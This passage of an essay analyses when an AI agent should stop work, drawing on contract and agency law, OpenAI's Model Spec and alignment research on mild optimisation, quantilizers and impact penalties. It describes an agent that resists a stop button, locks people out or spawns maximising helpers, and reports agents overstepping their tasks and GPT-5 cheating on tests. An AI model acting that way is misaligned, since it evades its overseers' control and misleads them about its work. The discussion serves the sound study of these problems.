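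Claude Code's /goal command records an "impossible" task as a failure. On the effort view, the software should also record whether the agent made a reasonable effort. An agent that stops after sensible attempts has done better than one that gives up immediately, even though neither produced the result.

### When trying costs almost nothing

A human employee gets tired, has other work and costs money by the hour, so it is usually obvious when further searching has become unreasonable. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and another search may cost only a few cents. If the UNIDROIT standard requires the effort that a reasonable performer "of the same kind" would make, an AI agent might have to keep trying almost forever.

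This worry is exaggerated for searches like the one for the cancellation fee. If the cost of each search fell by 99%, from $5 to 5 cents, the maximum number of searches the agent should make would rise only from four to 11, because after several failures each further failure roughly halves the chance that the next search will succeed.

Computing is also often the smallest cost of searching. The longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to find something that looks right but isn't, such as a fee from a draft that the company never adopted. If each search has a 1% chance of leading the agent to publish a wrong fee, and that would cost the company $200 in refunds and complaints, every search adds an expected cost of $2. The agent should then stop after six failures, even if computing costs only 5 cents. Continuing to search also delays the 57 finished pages, unless the agent submits them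 first.

The objection is much stronger for tasks that can always be improved. "Make this codebase better" has no single missing fact that becomes less likely to be found with each attempt. An agent may find a thousand small changes, each worth 10 cents and costing 5 cents, and under the rule ΔB > ΔC it should make them all. The agent would eventually stop if it included in ΔC the time people need to review each change, but agents may overlook that time because other people spend it.

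Courts have applied open-ended duties like this by comparing the performer with somebody else. In *Bloor*, the trial judge calculated damages by estimating what Ballantine's sales would have been if they had fallen only as fast as the combined sales of two similar beers, Rheingold and Schaefer. Friendly accepted the comparison even though it might overcompensate the plaintiff. A company could similarly tell its agent to spend about as much on improving the codebase as the last clean-up cost. But comparisons with human work will become less useful as agents get cheaper, since a company may reasonably want far more done when each improvement costs less. The principal has to set a budget or a narrower goal for such tasks, because reasonable effort doesn't determine when to stop.

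### The help pages

The effort view adds little about the 57 corrected pages, where the agent had the facts and owed a result. It is most useful for the other two pages. If the agent may contact someone who is likely to know the cancellation fee, it should ask them. Otherwise, it should try a few different searches. It should add a warning to the rare-feature page. It can then stop and report both pages as unresolved, with a list of what it tried. The agent's job is over, but the company still has two pages to fix, so the agent shouldn't describe the site as fully up to date.

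The view doesn't help the agent decide whether to label or delete the page on the withdrawn product, because either takes almost no effort. It also doesn't make the developer manual part of the job. A duty to try hard at one task doesn't create a second task, just as J&J's duty to make reasonable efforts didn't turn a 510(k) milestone into a De Novo one.

Without any other limit, the view could also encourage an agent to go too far. If one email to a colleague is worth sending, emailing 40 might be more likely to find the fee, and reading their private messages more likely still. The agent can weigh the time and annoyance this would cause against the expected benefit, but even a benefit that outweighed them wouldn't give it permission to read anyone's messages.

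## The view that the performer's authority sets the limits of the task

On this view, an agent may do only what its principal has authorised. Its part in the task ends when no authorised step would help, which can happen before the work is complete. If the agent needs to open a locked archive to correct the last page, it should stop and ask for permission, however easy and useful opening the archive would be.

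The view comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and employees. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law. A legal agent acts on the principal's behalf by agreement and remains "subject to the principal's right of control". This control covers every step of the work, whereas under the approval view it matters mostly at the end, when the principal accepts or rejects the work.

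### Express and implied authority

Express authority covers what the principal has spelled out, and implied authority covers what else a legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants done. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, a legal agent may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives.

Under this test, the legal agent must actually believe that the principal wants the step taken, and the belief must be reasonable. If the legal agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs, even if the words could mean something else. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the legal agent's position would have understood it to mean in context. The test applies when the legal agent acts, so a belief that was reasonable on Monday may not cover the same step on Friday. Under Section 8.09, the legal agent has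 a duty to stay within this authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions.

Delivery charges are a simple example. Desai and Riedl cite an article by the journalist Geoffrey Fowler about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Fowler had asked it to find cheap eggs and hadn't told it to buy any, so a human assistant in its place would have had no authority to spend anything. If he had asked for the eggs to be delivered, the assistant could have paid an ordinary delivery charge without checking, because delivery isn't free. Paying extra for priority delivery would be harder to justify, because he had asked for cheap eggs.

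A Kentucky court applied the idea to a vaguely defined job in *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990). A church hired one of its members, Bill Hogan, to paint the building. Part of it was too high for one person to paint alone, so he brought in his brother Sam, who fell from a ladder and broke his arm. Sam could claim workers' compensation only if the church had employed him. Nobody at the church had told Bill to hire Sam, and an elder had mentioned a different helper. The court still held that Bill had implied authority to hire Sam, because he needed help, the church had let him hire Sam for earlier jobs, and nobody had told him he must use the other man.

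The help-pages agent can reason about email similarly. If it needs a fact that only a colleague has, and staff normally ask each other such questions, sending one short email is incidental to the job. Reading the colleague's private messages isn't, even if the agent's account can open them, just as a caretaker may have keys to every office without being entitled to go through the desks. The agent's ability to publish, delete and send email shows only what the software permits, which may be far more than the company wants.

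### How authority ends

Agency law also has stopping rules. Under section 106 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, authority to achieve a specified result ends when the result is achieved, even by somebody else. An estate agent hired to find one tenant for a flat can't sign up a second after the first has moved in. If the owner finds the tenant, the authority ends either at once or only when the estate agent learns about the tenant, depending on what the owner told the estate agent.

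This view deals well with agents that keep working after they have succeeded. The agent's authority to correct a help page ends once the page is correct, so it shouldn't keep rewriting the page for style. If a colleague fixes the cancellation page while the agent is still searching for the fee, the agent should leave that page alone too. To notice such fixes, the agent should check the current version of a page before editing it.

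But the rule needs a specified result, and a task such as "make this codebase better" doesn't have one. Under section 105 of the older Restatement, authority with no stated end lapses after a reasonable time. This is only a partial answer, because what counts as reasonable depends on the job, and someone still has to estimate it.

Authority can also end because the facts have changed. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement (Third), it ends when circumstances should lead the legal agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. Suppose a landowner tells a broker to sell a field for $50,000, and the next day the broker learns that a neighbour has struck oil. The owner hasn't withdrawn the instruction, but the broker shouldn't sell at that price without checking with the owner.

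The agent correcting the help pages might find an announcement that the company will replace the whole site on Monday. Any pages it corrected over the weekend would soon disappear, so it should pause and ask whether the company still wants the work, even though 20 pages remain uncorrected and nobody has cancelled the task.

This rule can only take authority away. A broker who hears about the oil does not gain the authority to drill for it. Similarly, an agent that discovers its task has become pointless has a reason to stop, but not permission to start on whatever it thinks the company would now prefer.

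### Unrequested extras and emergencies

A performer who does more than the principal asked usually can't claim payment for the extra work. In *Taylor v Laird* (1856), a man hired to command a ship on an expedition up the Niger gave up the command partway through, then helped to work the ship home. He sued for wages for the return journey and lost, because the owner hadn't known about his new role and so couldn't have refused it. Chief Baron Pollock reasoned that using a benefit you had no chance to refuse doesn't show that you agreed to pay for it.

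The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, even though it doesn't bill for extra work, because the owner's complaint was that he had no chance to refuse. If the agent rewrites the developer manual unasked, somebody has to review the changes, and the team that owns the manual may have to explain them to its readers. Unrequested work takes up people's time, and they can't always undo it easily.

American law makes a narrow exception for emergencies. Under section 21 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, someone who protects another person's property without being asked may recover money if the circumstances justified stepping in and it was reasonable to assume the owner would have wanted the help. The amount is the smaller of the loss avoided and a reasonable charge. A neighbour who pays a plumber $300 to stop a leak that would have caused $5,000 of damage can recover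 $300. If the leak would have ruined only a $100 rug, the neighbour can recover $100.

That rule is about payment. Section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency sets a separate test for a legal agent's power to act in an emergency. Something unforeseen must have happened that the instructions don't cover, and the legal agent must be unable in practice to reach the principal. The legal agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge.

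Two English railway cases show why it matters whether the owner can be reached. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a horse arrived at a station at night and nobody collected it. The railway put it in a stable and later recovered the £17 cost of its keep. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and a strike delayed a load of tomatoes at Weymouth. The tomatoes were starting to rot, so the railway sold them locally, which may well have been sensible. But the railway had to pay damages because it could have contacted the owner first and didn't.

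An AI agent can usually send a message in seconds, so most of its supposed emergencies will be more like the case of the tomatoes than that of the horse. The emergency power also covers only what the principal has entrusted to the agent. If the help-pages agent finds dangerous instructions on a page and nobody answers its messages, it may hide the page. If it notices a suspicious transfer in the accounts department, it should raise the alarm but not freeze the payment, because the company has not entrusted its money to the agent.

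### Where the analogy strains

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on agency law to identify three problems with AI agents. They may know things their principals don't, they have discretion over how to carry out instructions, and they may not be loyal. He doubts that the bonuses, monitoring and lawsuits firms can use with human employees will work on AI agents. An agent has no use for a bonus and no assets to lose in a lawsuit. It may also take thousands of steps before anyone checks its work, and its reasons for taking them are hard to reconstruct. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and assign liability for it.

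Desai and Riedl agree that agency law can't simply be applied to software, but they think Kolt's proposals are too broad for engineers to build. They treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to achieve, and look for technical ways to meet it. One is the API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program will accept from another. If the company website's API accepts edits but no deletions from the agent, the agent can't delete a page, whatever it concludes the company wants, whereas a human employee only has a duty not to delete it.

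For bans that can be stated in advance, this is clearly better than relying on the agent's judgment. It helps much less with the boundaries that make open-ended tasks difficult. An API can block all email, or all email to customers, but it can't easily distinguish a reasonable first question to a colleague from the fortieth, or a needed correction from a third rewrite for style. Desai and Riedl point out that agents built on language models, unlike older software, have no obvious limit on the actions they might generate. Somebody still has to teach the agent what its principal would want in the cases an API can't distinguish.

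Desai and Riedl also accuse Kolt of neglecting third parties, the outsiders a legal agent deals with. Their example is Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a legal agent in its own right would give companies a similar excuse. The company with the help pages therefore can't count on disowning a wrong refund policy on the grounds that the agent had no authority to publish it. Limits on an agent's authority have to constrain it before it acts, since they may do little to protect the company afterwards.

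Desai and Riedl think computer scientists should also borrow the duty of loyalty from agency law. This duty affects when an AI agent should stop, because a company that charges for its agent by usage earns more the longer the agent runs, like a lawyer paid by the hour. A loyal legal agent would not prolong the work to increase someone's fees, and an AI agent shouldn't either.

### OpenAI's rules on scope

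OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains rules that resemble agency law. The October 2025 version requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). The product can establish this scope, as when a user switches on an option to apply code changes automatically. The agent can also propose a scope, as a consulting firm does in a statement of work.

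In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London with flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. Before it books anything, the agent lists what it plans to reserve, says that it will assume non-stop flights, and proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The user can correct all of this in one reply. Applied to the help pages, the rules might produce a scope like this:

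| What the scope had to settle | A possible scope for the help pages |
|---|---|
| Which sub-goals the agent may pursue | Correct the 60 help pages; look up facts in the product database and support archive |
| Which side effects are acceptable | Publish corrections; spend up to $50; email each page's last editor once |
| When the agent must pause | Before it deletes a page or edits anything outside the help pages |
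| When the shutdown timer runs out | After 24 hours, unless the company confirms a new scope |
| What limits apply to sub-agents | The same ones, including any later order to stop |

Within its scope, the agent still had to keep side effects small and prefer steps it could reverse itself. A side effect is a change that the task did not call for, though OpenAI uses the term more broadly, to include money spent and emails sent. In OpenAI's example of a good response to a user who asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, the agent offers to archive them instead and shows the user which newsletters it would cancel. This is more cautious than agency law requires, since the user has given express authority to delete. An agent can delete six months of email before anybody notices a mistake, so it has reason to check even where a human assistant might seem fussy for asking.

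The timer fixes in advance how long the agent's authority lasts, whereas agency law allows a "reasonable time". If the timer runs out when the agent has corrected 40 pages, the agent must stop there and ask for a new scope. Without the rule on sub-agents, an agent that may not delete pages could start a second agent to delete them. OpenAI also banned starting any sub-agent without explicit authorisation, which is similar to the rule that a legal agent needs authority to appoint another.

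OpenAI also warned against making scopes so narrow that users confirm everything out of habit, as Anthropic's testers tended to.

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, with some relevant changes. The new version tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. It also moves the rule on controlling side effects from "root" level, where nobody can override it, to "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it.

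Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, although an AI model he consulted predicted it would make no practical difference. The demotion brings the rule closer to agency law, in which the limits exist for the principal's benefit and the principal can widen them. That is reasonable when the side effects fall on the principal's own files and money, but less reassuring when they fall on outsiders, because a company can't consent on behalf of the customers its agent emails.

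Another addition closely matches the rule that authority ends when the principal would no longer agree. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent has standing permission to pay a user's bills but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. The permission covered routine payments, and a new account number is a common sign of fraud. Under the new version, models should also treat a request made in one context as a one-off unless the user says otherwise. So if the company once let an agent delete an obsolete page, the agent shouldn't assume it may delete the next one.

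These are goals for the models' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### Helpful steps outside the scope

OpenAI's 2025 rules differed most from agency law on steps that would help the principal but fall outside the agreed scope. OpenAI banned such steps and said that "no exceptions apply", even when a step seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would be much better, the agent had to ask for it.

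The contrast is smaller than it looks. Agency law doesn't let a legal agent exceed its authority for the principal's own good either, except in an emergency. But it defines authority broadly enough to cover many steps the principal didn't mention. OpenAI also expects its models to use some initiative. Its *our approach to the model spec* describes models that fill in the details of vague instructions while controlling side effects, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

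Agency law and OpenAI's 2025 rule differ mainly in doubtful cases. A legal agent who makes a reasonable mistake about the principal's wishes has still acted with authority. Under OpenAI's rule, a reasonable guess isn't enough to extend the scope, because the user has to share the understanding.

Agency law's approach has clear advantages. Nobody can list every step in advance, and a painter who needed the church's permission to buy a brush would be useless. A principal who gives someone an open-ended task is usually paying partly to avoid thinking about the details. And in an emergency, a rule without exceptions could require an agent to allow a disaster that it could easily prevent.

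OpenAI's strictness is easier to defend for AI agents than for people. A human assistant who oversteps can be sued or dismissed, and usually knows the office well enough to sense which unrequested actions would cause trouble. An AI agent may have only an eight-word instruction and whatever it finds in the files. The same model also works for many principals at once, so one bad habit can do damage in thousands of companies before anyone corrects it. In experiments, agents have already overstepped in ordinary tasks.

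A rough calculation shows where each approach works best. Let p be the chance that the principal would want the extra step, L the loss if they wouldn't, q the chance that they would catch an unwanted step if asked, and c the cost of asking. Leaving delay aside, asking is better than going ahead when

q × (1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the principal wants a step, the principal would catch 80% of unwanted steps if asked, and a question costs $2 of their time. If the step is a deletion that could lose $500, asking saves an expected $20, so the agent should ask. If the step is an edit that someone could undo for $10, asking saves an expected 40 cents, so the agent should make the edit and mention it.

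If the agent has asked so many questions that the principal now catches only 5% of unwanted steps, asking about the deletion saves just $1.25, which is less than asking costs. The expected loss from deleting is still $25, though, so the agent should leave the page where it is unless the deletion is worth more than that.

So implied authority is the better rule for small steps that the agent can undo and that clearly serve its task. The agent should need explicit permission for deletions, new spending and anything that affects people outside the task. A company can mostly solve the emergency problem in advance by writing into the scope that the agent may hide a dangerous page if nobody responds within an hour, so that no exception is needed.

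### The help pages

The developer manual is outside the agent's authority. The company asked the agent to update the help pages, and the agent can do that without touching the manual, so editing it is neither necessary nor incidental to the job. The agent has reason to tell the company that the manual is out of date. Editing the manual would be within its authority if the company had regularly, and not just once, treated the manual as part of "the help pages" in earlier updates, as the church had regularly let Bill Hogan hire his brother.

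The agent shouldn't delete the page on the withdrawn product either, because labelling the product as withdrawn is enough to bring the page up to date. A written company policy of removing such pages might give a human employee implied authority to delete this one. But an AI agent that found the policy should still ask first, or archive the page where someone can restore it, since the policy may be old or have exceptions that everyone in the office knows about.

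For the two pages without facts, the agent may search the sources the company has given it for the job and email the colleague most likely to know. If those steps fail and any further step would need wider access, the agent has reached the limit of its authority. It should then report the two pages as unresolved and say what access would help. But an agent whose goal is 60 correct pages still has an incentive to interpret its authority broadly.

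## The view that the stopping point must be built into the agent's goal

Instructions, budgets and permissions limit an agent from outside. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, think the limit has to be part of the goal itself. On this view, a task is finished when the agent's goal gives it nothing to gain from further work. If the goal still rewards more work, the agent has a reason to get around the outside limits.

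### The cauldron that is never full enough

The standard example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until it floods the room. Nate Soares used it in a 2017 talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, when he was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He treats the broom as a program that predicts the score each available action would bring and picks an action with a high expected score.

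Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. This goal is less limited than it looks. Extra water earns nothing, but the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because there might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares's broom is 99.9% sure. Suppose instead that the broom is 99% sure, and that each further round of checking, guarding and refilling halves the remaining doubt.

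| Extra rounds so far | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain from one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 99.75% | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 99.875% | 0.000625 |
| 10 | 99.999% | 0.000005 |

All the extra rounds together can add at most 0.01 to the expected score. But each round adds something and stopping adds nothing, so an agent that maximizes this score never stops.

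This result depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the broom maximises its expected score. If its rule were instead to stop at 95%, it would have stopped before the first extra round.

Another assumption is that effort carries no penalty. If each round carried a penalty of 0.001 on the same scale, the broom would stop after three rounds, because the fourth would add only 0.000625. Goetz and Scott proposed this stopping rule for "best efforts" clauses.

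The argument also assumes that side effects don't lower the agent's score, and adding a penalty for effort doesn't fix this. Suppose most of the remaining doubt comes from the chance that somebody will empty the cauldron. Locking everyone out of the room takes the broom a second, adds 0.008 to the chance of success and carries an effort penalty of 0.001. A broom penalized only for its own effort will lock the door. It will leave the door unlocked only if its score also includes the trouble that locking it causes other people.

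Soares attributes the failure to the terms missing from the score and to maximising expected score, which together mean that "even small errors in the system's objective function will blow up". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) qualifies this with a simple proof. If the score is within ε of the true value for every plan the agent could choose, the highest-scoring plan is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. This is because the score can understate the best plan's value by at most ε and overstate the chosen plan's value by at most ε. If the error is at most 0.05 for every plan, the agent loses at most 0.1.

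Small errors in the score are harmless if they are small for every possible plan. A score is dangerous when it looks accurate on the plans its designers tested but is badly wrong about one they never considered, such as flooding the room. An agent that searches widely for high scores is likely to find that plan.

Mickey could try to switch the broom off, but the broom has a reason to prevent this if being switched off lowers its expected score. Soares considers changing the broom's goal to "be suspended" once somebody presses a stop button. The broom then has a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it, depending on which makes a high score easier to get. The designers could set the two scores equal so that the broom has no preference, but it would then act as if nobody will ever press the button. It would have no reason to avoid building helpers that ignore the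 button.

### Good enough instead of best

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing broom might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It could then pour in the water, estimate a 99% chance that the cauldron was full, and stop.

This rule is weak because it allows the broom to stop but doesn't require it to. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes a 95% threshold, however extreme its methods. An agent could also meet the threshold by building another agent that maximises. Coding agents can already start sub-agents, and a help-pages agent with a target of 95% accuracy could tell one to make every page perfect by any means.

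Simon's own idea is less vulnerable than this, because his satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first acceptable one. If an agent considers ordinary steps before drastic ones, it will rarely reach the drastic ones. But the agent's safety then depends on its search order, which someone also has to design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has suggested building systems for limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with "bounded amounts of effort and resources". The value the system assigns to a finished task must not rise with the effort it puts in. Such a system could ask its users questions before and during each task, and its designers could limit its abilities to what the tasks require.

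The way such a system should work is called mild optimisation. Asked to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops, without trying to make tiny improvements to its score. Mild optimisation is different from having few side effects. Arbital warns that an agent could try as hard as possible to reduce its side effects to zero, and behave strangely as a result. Such an agent working on help pages might spend hours reversing harmless formatting changes made by the editing software. The article therefore recommends combining a small, achievable goal with mild optimisation and a penalty for side effects.

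So far, though, mild optimisation is mainly a description of the behaviour people want, and nobody has turned it into a reliable method. The hardest part is delegation, because the easiest course for an agent designed to save effort may be to build a maximiser and let it do the work.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital's article that a system needing a human order for every medium- or long-term decision would soon take an impractical amount of human effort. He preferred a system that predicts what order a person would give and asks only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that predicting people this well was probably much harder than teaching a system to avoid unnecessary effects and report the large ones. Christiano's design would suit a company that wants to give eight-word instructions, but the stopping point would then depend on how accurately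 the system guesses what the company wants.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how unusual an agent's choices can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the rule for her "quantilizer". The quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take each. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

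Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this useful:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. With q = 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If each action is assigned an amount of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is also at most ten times that of the base distribution.

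Suppose a human editor might update the help pages in 1,000 equally likely ways. One is to delete every page that is hard to correct. This gets the highest score, because no incorrect pages remain, but it costs the company $500.

| Who chooses the plan | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A human editor | 0.1% | $0.50 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% | $5 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% | $50 |
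| A maximiser | 100% | $500 |

A quantilizer is also less likely to delegate to a maximiser, because people updating help pages rarely build maximisers. It has no stopping rule, but it would usually stop where people do, since plans that go on forever are rare in the base distribution. This resembles the legal standard of what a reasonable performer of the same kind would do.

The weakness is that a quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If that distribution reflects the work of editors who often delete awkward pages, the quantilizer will often delete them too. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and repetition can weaken the cost bound too. If a harmful action has a base probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose it 1% of the time. Over 100 separate choices at that rate, it has about a 63% chance of choosing the action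 at least once.

Carey shows that the guarantee holds only when there is a limit to how far the score can underestimate an action. If the score can underestimate actions without limit but overestimate them only by a limited amount, either imitating people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the agent was supposed to move forward but its score depended on how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. On the leaning task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat an agent that only imitated human demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. One of those, a pinball game, was the only task the theoretical guarantee covered. Most of the benefit therefore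 seems to come from staying close to what people do, with less coming from ranking those actions by score.

### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty reduces an agent's score according to how much the agent changes the world. If designers listed the changes they want to avoid, they would miss some. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which needs no list. It relies on the idea that a damaging change usually affects an agent's ability to achieve many other goals. Breaking a vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

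The method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and replaces its ordinary score R with:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from then on, if it tried. The designers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty.

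Suppose the help-pages agent has three auxiliary goals, each with a value of 10 if it does nothing. Correcting a page changes the values to 10, 9 and 10, for a penalty of 1. Deleting it changes them to 10, 4 and 1, for a penalty of 15. The scale is 30. At λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the penalty lowers the score for correcting the page by about 0.02 and the score for deleting it by about 0.34. If the ordinary scores were 0.1 for correcting and 0.12 for deleting, the new scores would be about 0.08 and −0.22, so the agent would correct the page.

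The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, because staying on increases what it can achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The full version, which plans several steps ahead, avoided the side effect in all five. An ordinary learning agent failed in three, and a version of the method without planning failed in one because it disabled its off-switch.

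In one of the worlds, a badly designed penalty can lead the agent to undo finished work. The agent gets a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Some versions of the agent measured impact against a world in which they had never acted. In that world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a continuing side effect. These agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A help-pages agent with the same flaw could correct a page, get credit for it and then restore the old text. The full method avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

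The most awkward result is that too high a λ can keep an agent from ever finishing its task. In four of the five worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. All the Qᵢ values fall to zero, so finishing is penalized as if it were damage. PENALTY equals SCALE, and the agent's score for finishing is 1 − λ. The agent finishes at λ = 0.67, where the score is 0.33, but never at λ = 1.2, where it is −0.2.

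Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that this gives no principled way to meet a chosen safety target and no guarantee about how often the agent will break its limits. The method also requires the Qᵢ values, which are easy to learn in a tiny grid world but not for a company's website. Overman and Bayati are promoting their own alternative, but these problems are serious obstacles to using the method on an open-ended task.

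### What is left of the legal views

Contract law developed for people who have other things to do, such as a builder who has a reason to stop when a house is finished, even if his contract never mentions stopping, because he can start on the next one. People also get bored, whereas a program, as Soares notes, can keep searching for better actions forever. A person's limited time works like an unwritten completion condition, and the designers of an AI agent have to supply a substitute.

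This helps to explain why the contract cases are mostly about doing too little. Kent's builders failed to check the pipe, and Falstaff cut its spending on Ballantine's beer. A party paid a fixed price usually keeps whatever it saves, so courts have to protect the other side against skimped work and seldom have to stop anyone from doing more than they were paid for.

The prospect of paying damages also influences people and companies before anyone goes to court, but an AI agent, as Kolt noted, has no assets to lose. The threat of a lawsuit may make the company that built or used the agent design its stopping points carefully, but it doesn't affect the agent's own choices unless the designers make it part of the agent's goal. Courts also judge after the event, when damages can compensate for a deleted page but can't recover its contents.

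The doctrines depend on these facts to different degrees:

| Doctrine | What it relies on with people | What remains for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact performance | The threat of losing payment | A definition of enough work, with no built-in reason to stop there |
| Substantial performance | A court that weighs the shortfall afterwards | A "good enough" threshold, if somebody sets it beforehand |
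| Satisfaction clauses | An approver who judges honestly | A useful check, unless the agent's goal rewards it for winning approval |
| Efforts clauses | A performer with other uses for its time and money | The comparison of costs and benefits, if the agent counts other people's costs |
| Limits on authority | The threat of a lawsuit or dismissal | The limits themselves, if software enforces them |

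Agency law applies best here, because it already limits people who do too much on someone else's behalf. But an agent that maximises a score may treat such a limit as a penalty to weigh against gains. If deleting a page loses it 10 points, for example, it will still delete the page whenever doing so gains 11. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls this "boundary trading" and argues that optimisation-based systems can't obey norms the way a real agent does.

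This is a good argument against expressing firm limits as penalties, but it doesn't show that an optimiser can never respect a limit. If the website's software refuses deletions, the agent can't make them, however much they would raise its score. But Turner and colleagues point out that designers may not know every constraint in advance.

People who hold the alignment view also risk overlooking skimped work, the problem that contract law was designed to address. Agents in Liu's live test often stopped before they had enough evidence, and making an agent more willing to stop could cause this to happen more often. The rules against skimped work therefore still matter, even though the threat of lost pay no longer enforces them.

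### Whether today's agents maximise anything

One reply to the cauldron argument is that developers don't build language-model agents to work like Mickey's broom. A language model first learns to predict text, and nothing in that process gives it a fixed score to maximise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have to train a model to act as an optimiser, and that this is hard.

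They tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, using the decomposition:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

The error is mostly bias if ten brooms all flood the room, and mostly variance if they do different things, such as flooding the room, watering the garden or wandering off. The researchers tested models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers per question from each model. The share of errors that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

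If this holds for open-ended work, an agent on a long job is more likely to lose track of the task than to guard its results forever. A step limit or an outside checker would help more with losing track than a redesigned goal would.

The models in the study date from 2025, and variance's growing share of the error doesn't show whether bias is growing or shrinking in absolute terms. A more important limitation is that most of the tasks had clear targets. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers specify the training objective badly, the gap between that objective and the intended one will become the main source of error as models improve. Open-ended tasks are especially hard to specify, so this exception could cover much of the work people give agents.

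Defenders of the cauldron argument can also point to reinforcement learning. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers use this method to strengthen behaviour that earns a reward. Suppose a coding agent's reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, with no penalty for extra steps or side effects. That reward has the same structure as the broom's score. Training doesn't insert the score into the model as a goal, but it may favour models that act as if it were one. GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench fits this explanation, as does the sharp fall in cheating when the researchers gave it an approved way to stop. However, the experiment didn't test how training had caused the cheating.

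*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested directly for runaway behaviour in two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model had to keep quantities near a target for 100 steps, with ten runs per task. With one quantity, the closest equivalent to the cauldron, both models mostly succeeded. With two, they sometimes kept increasing one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for a few steps, then kept adding until the quantity was 10,978 units above a target of 100.

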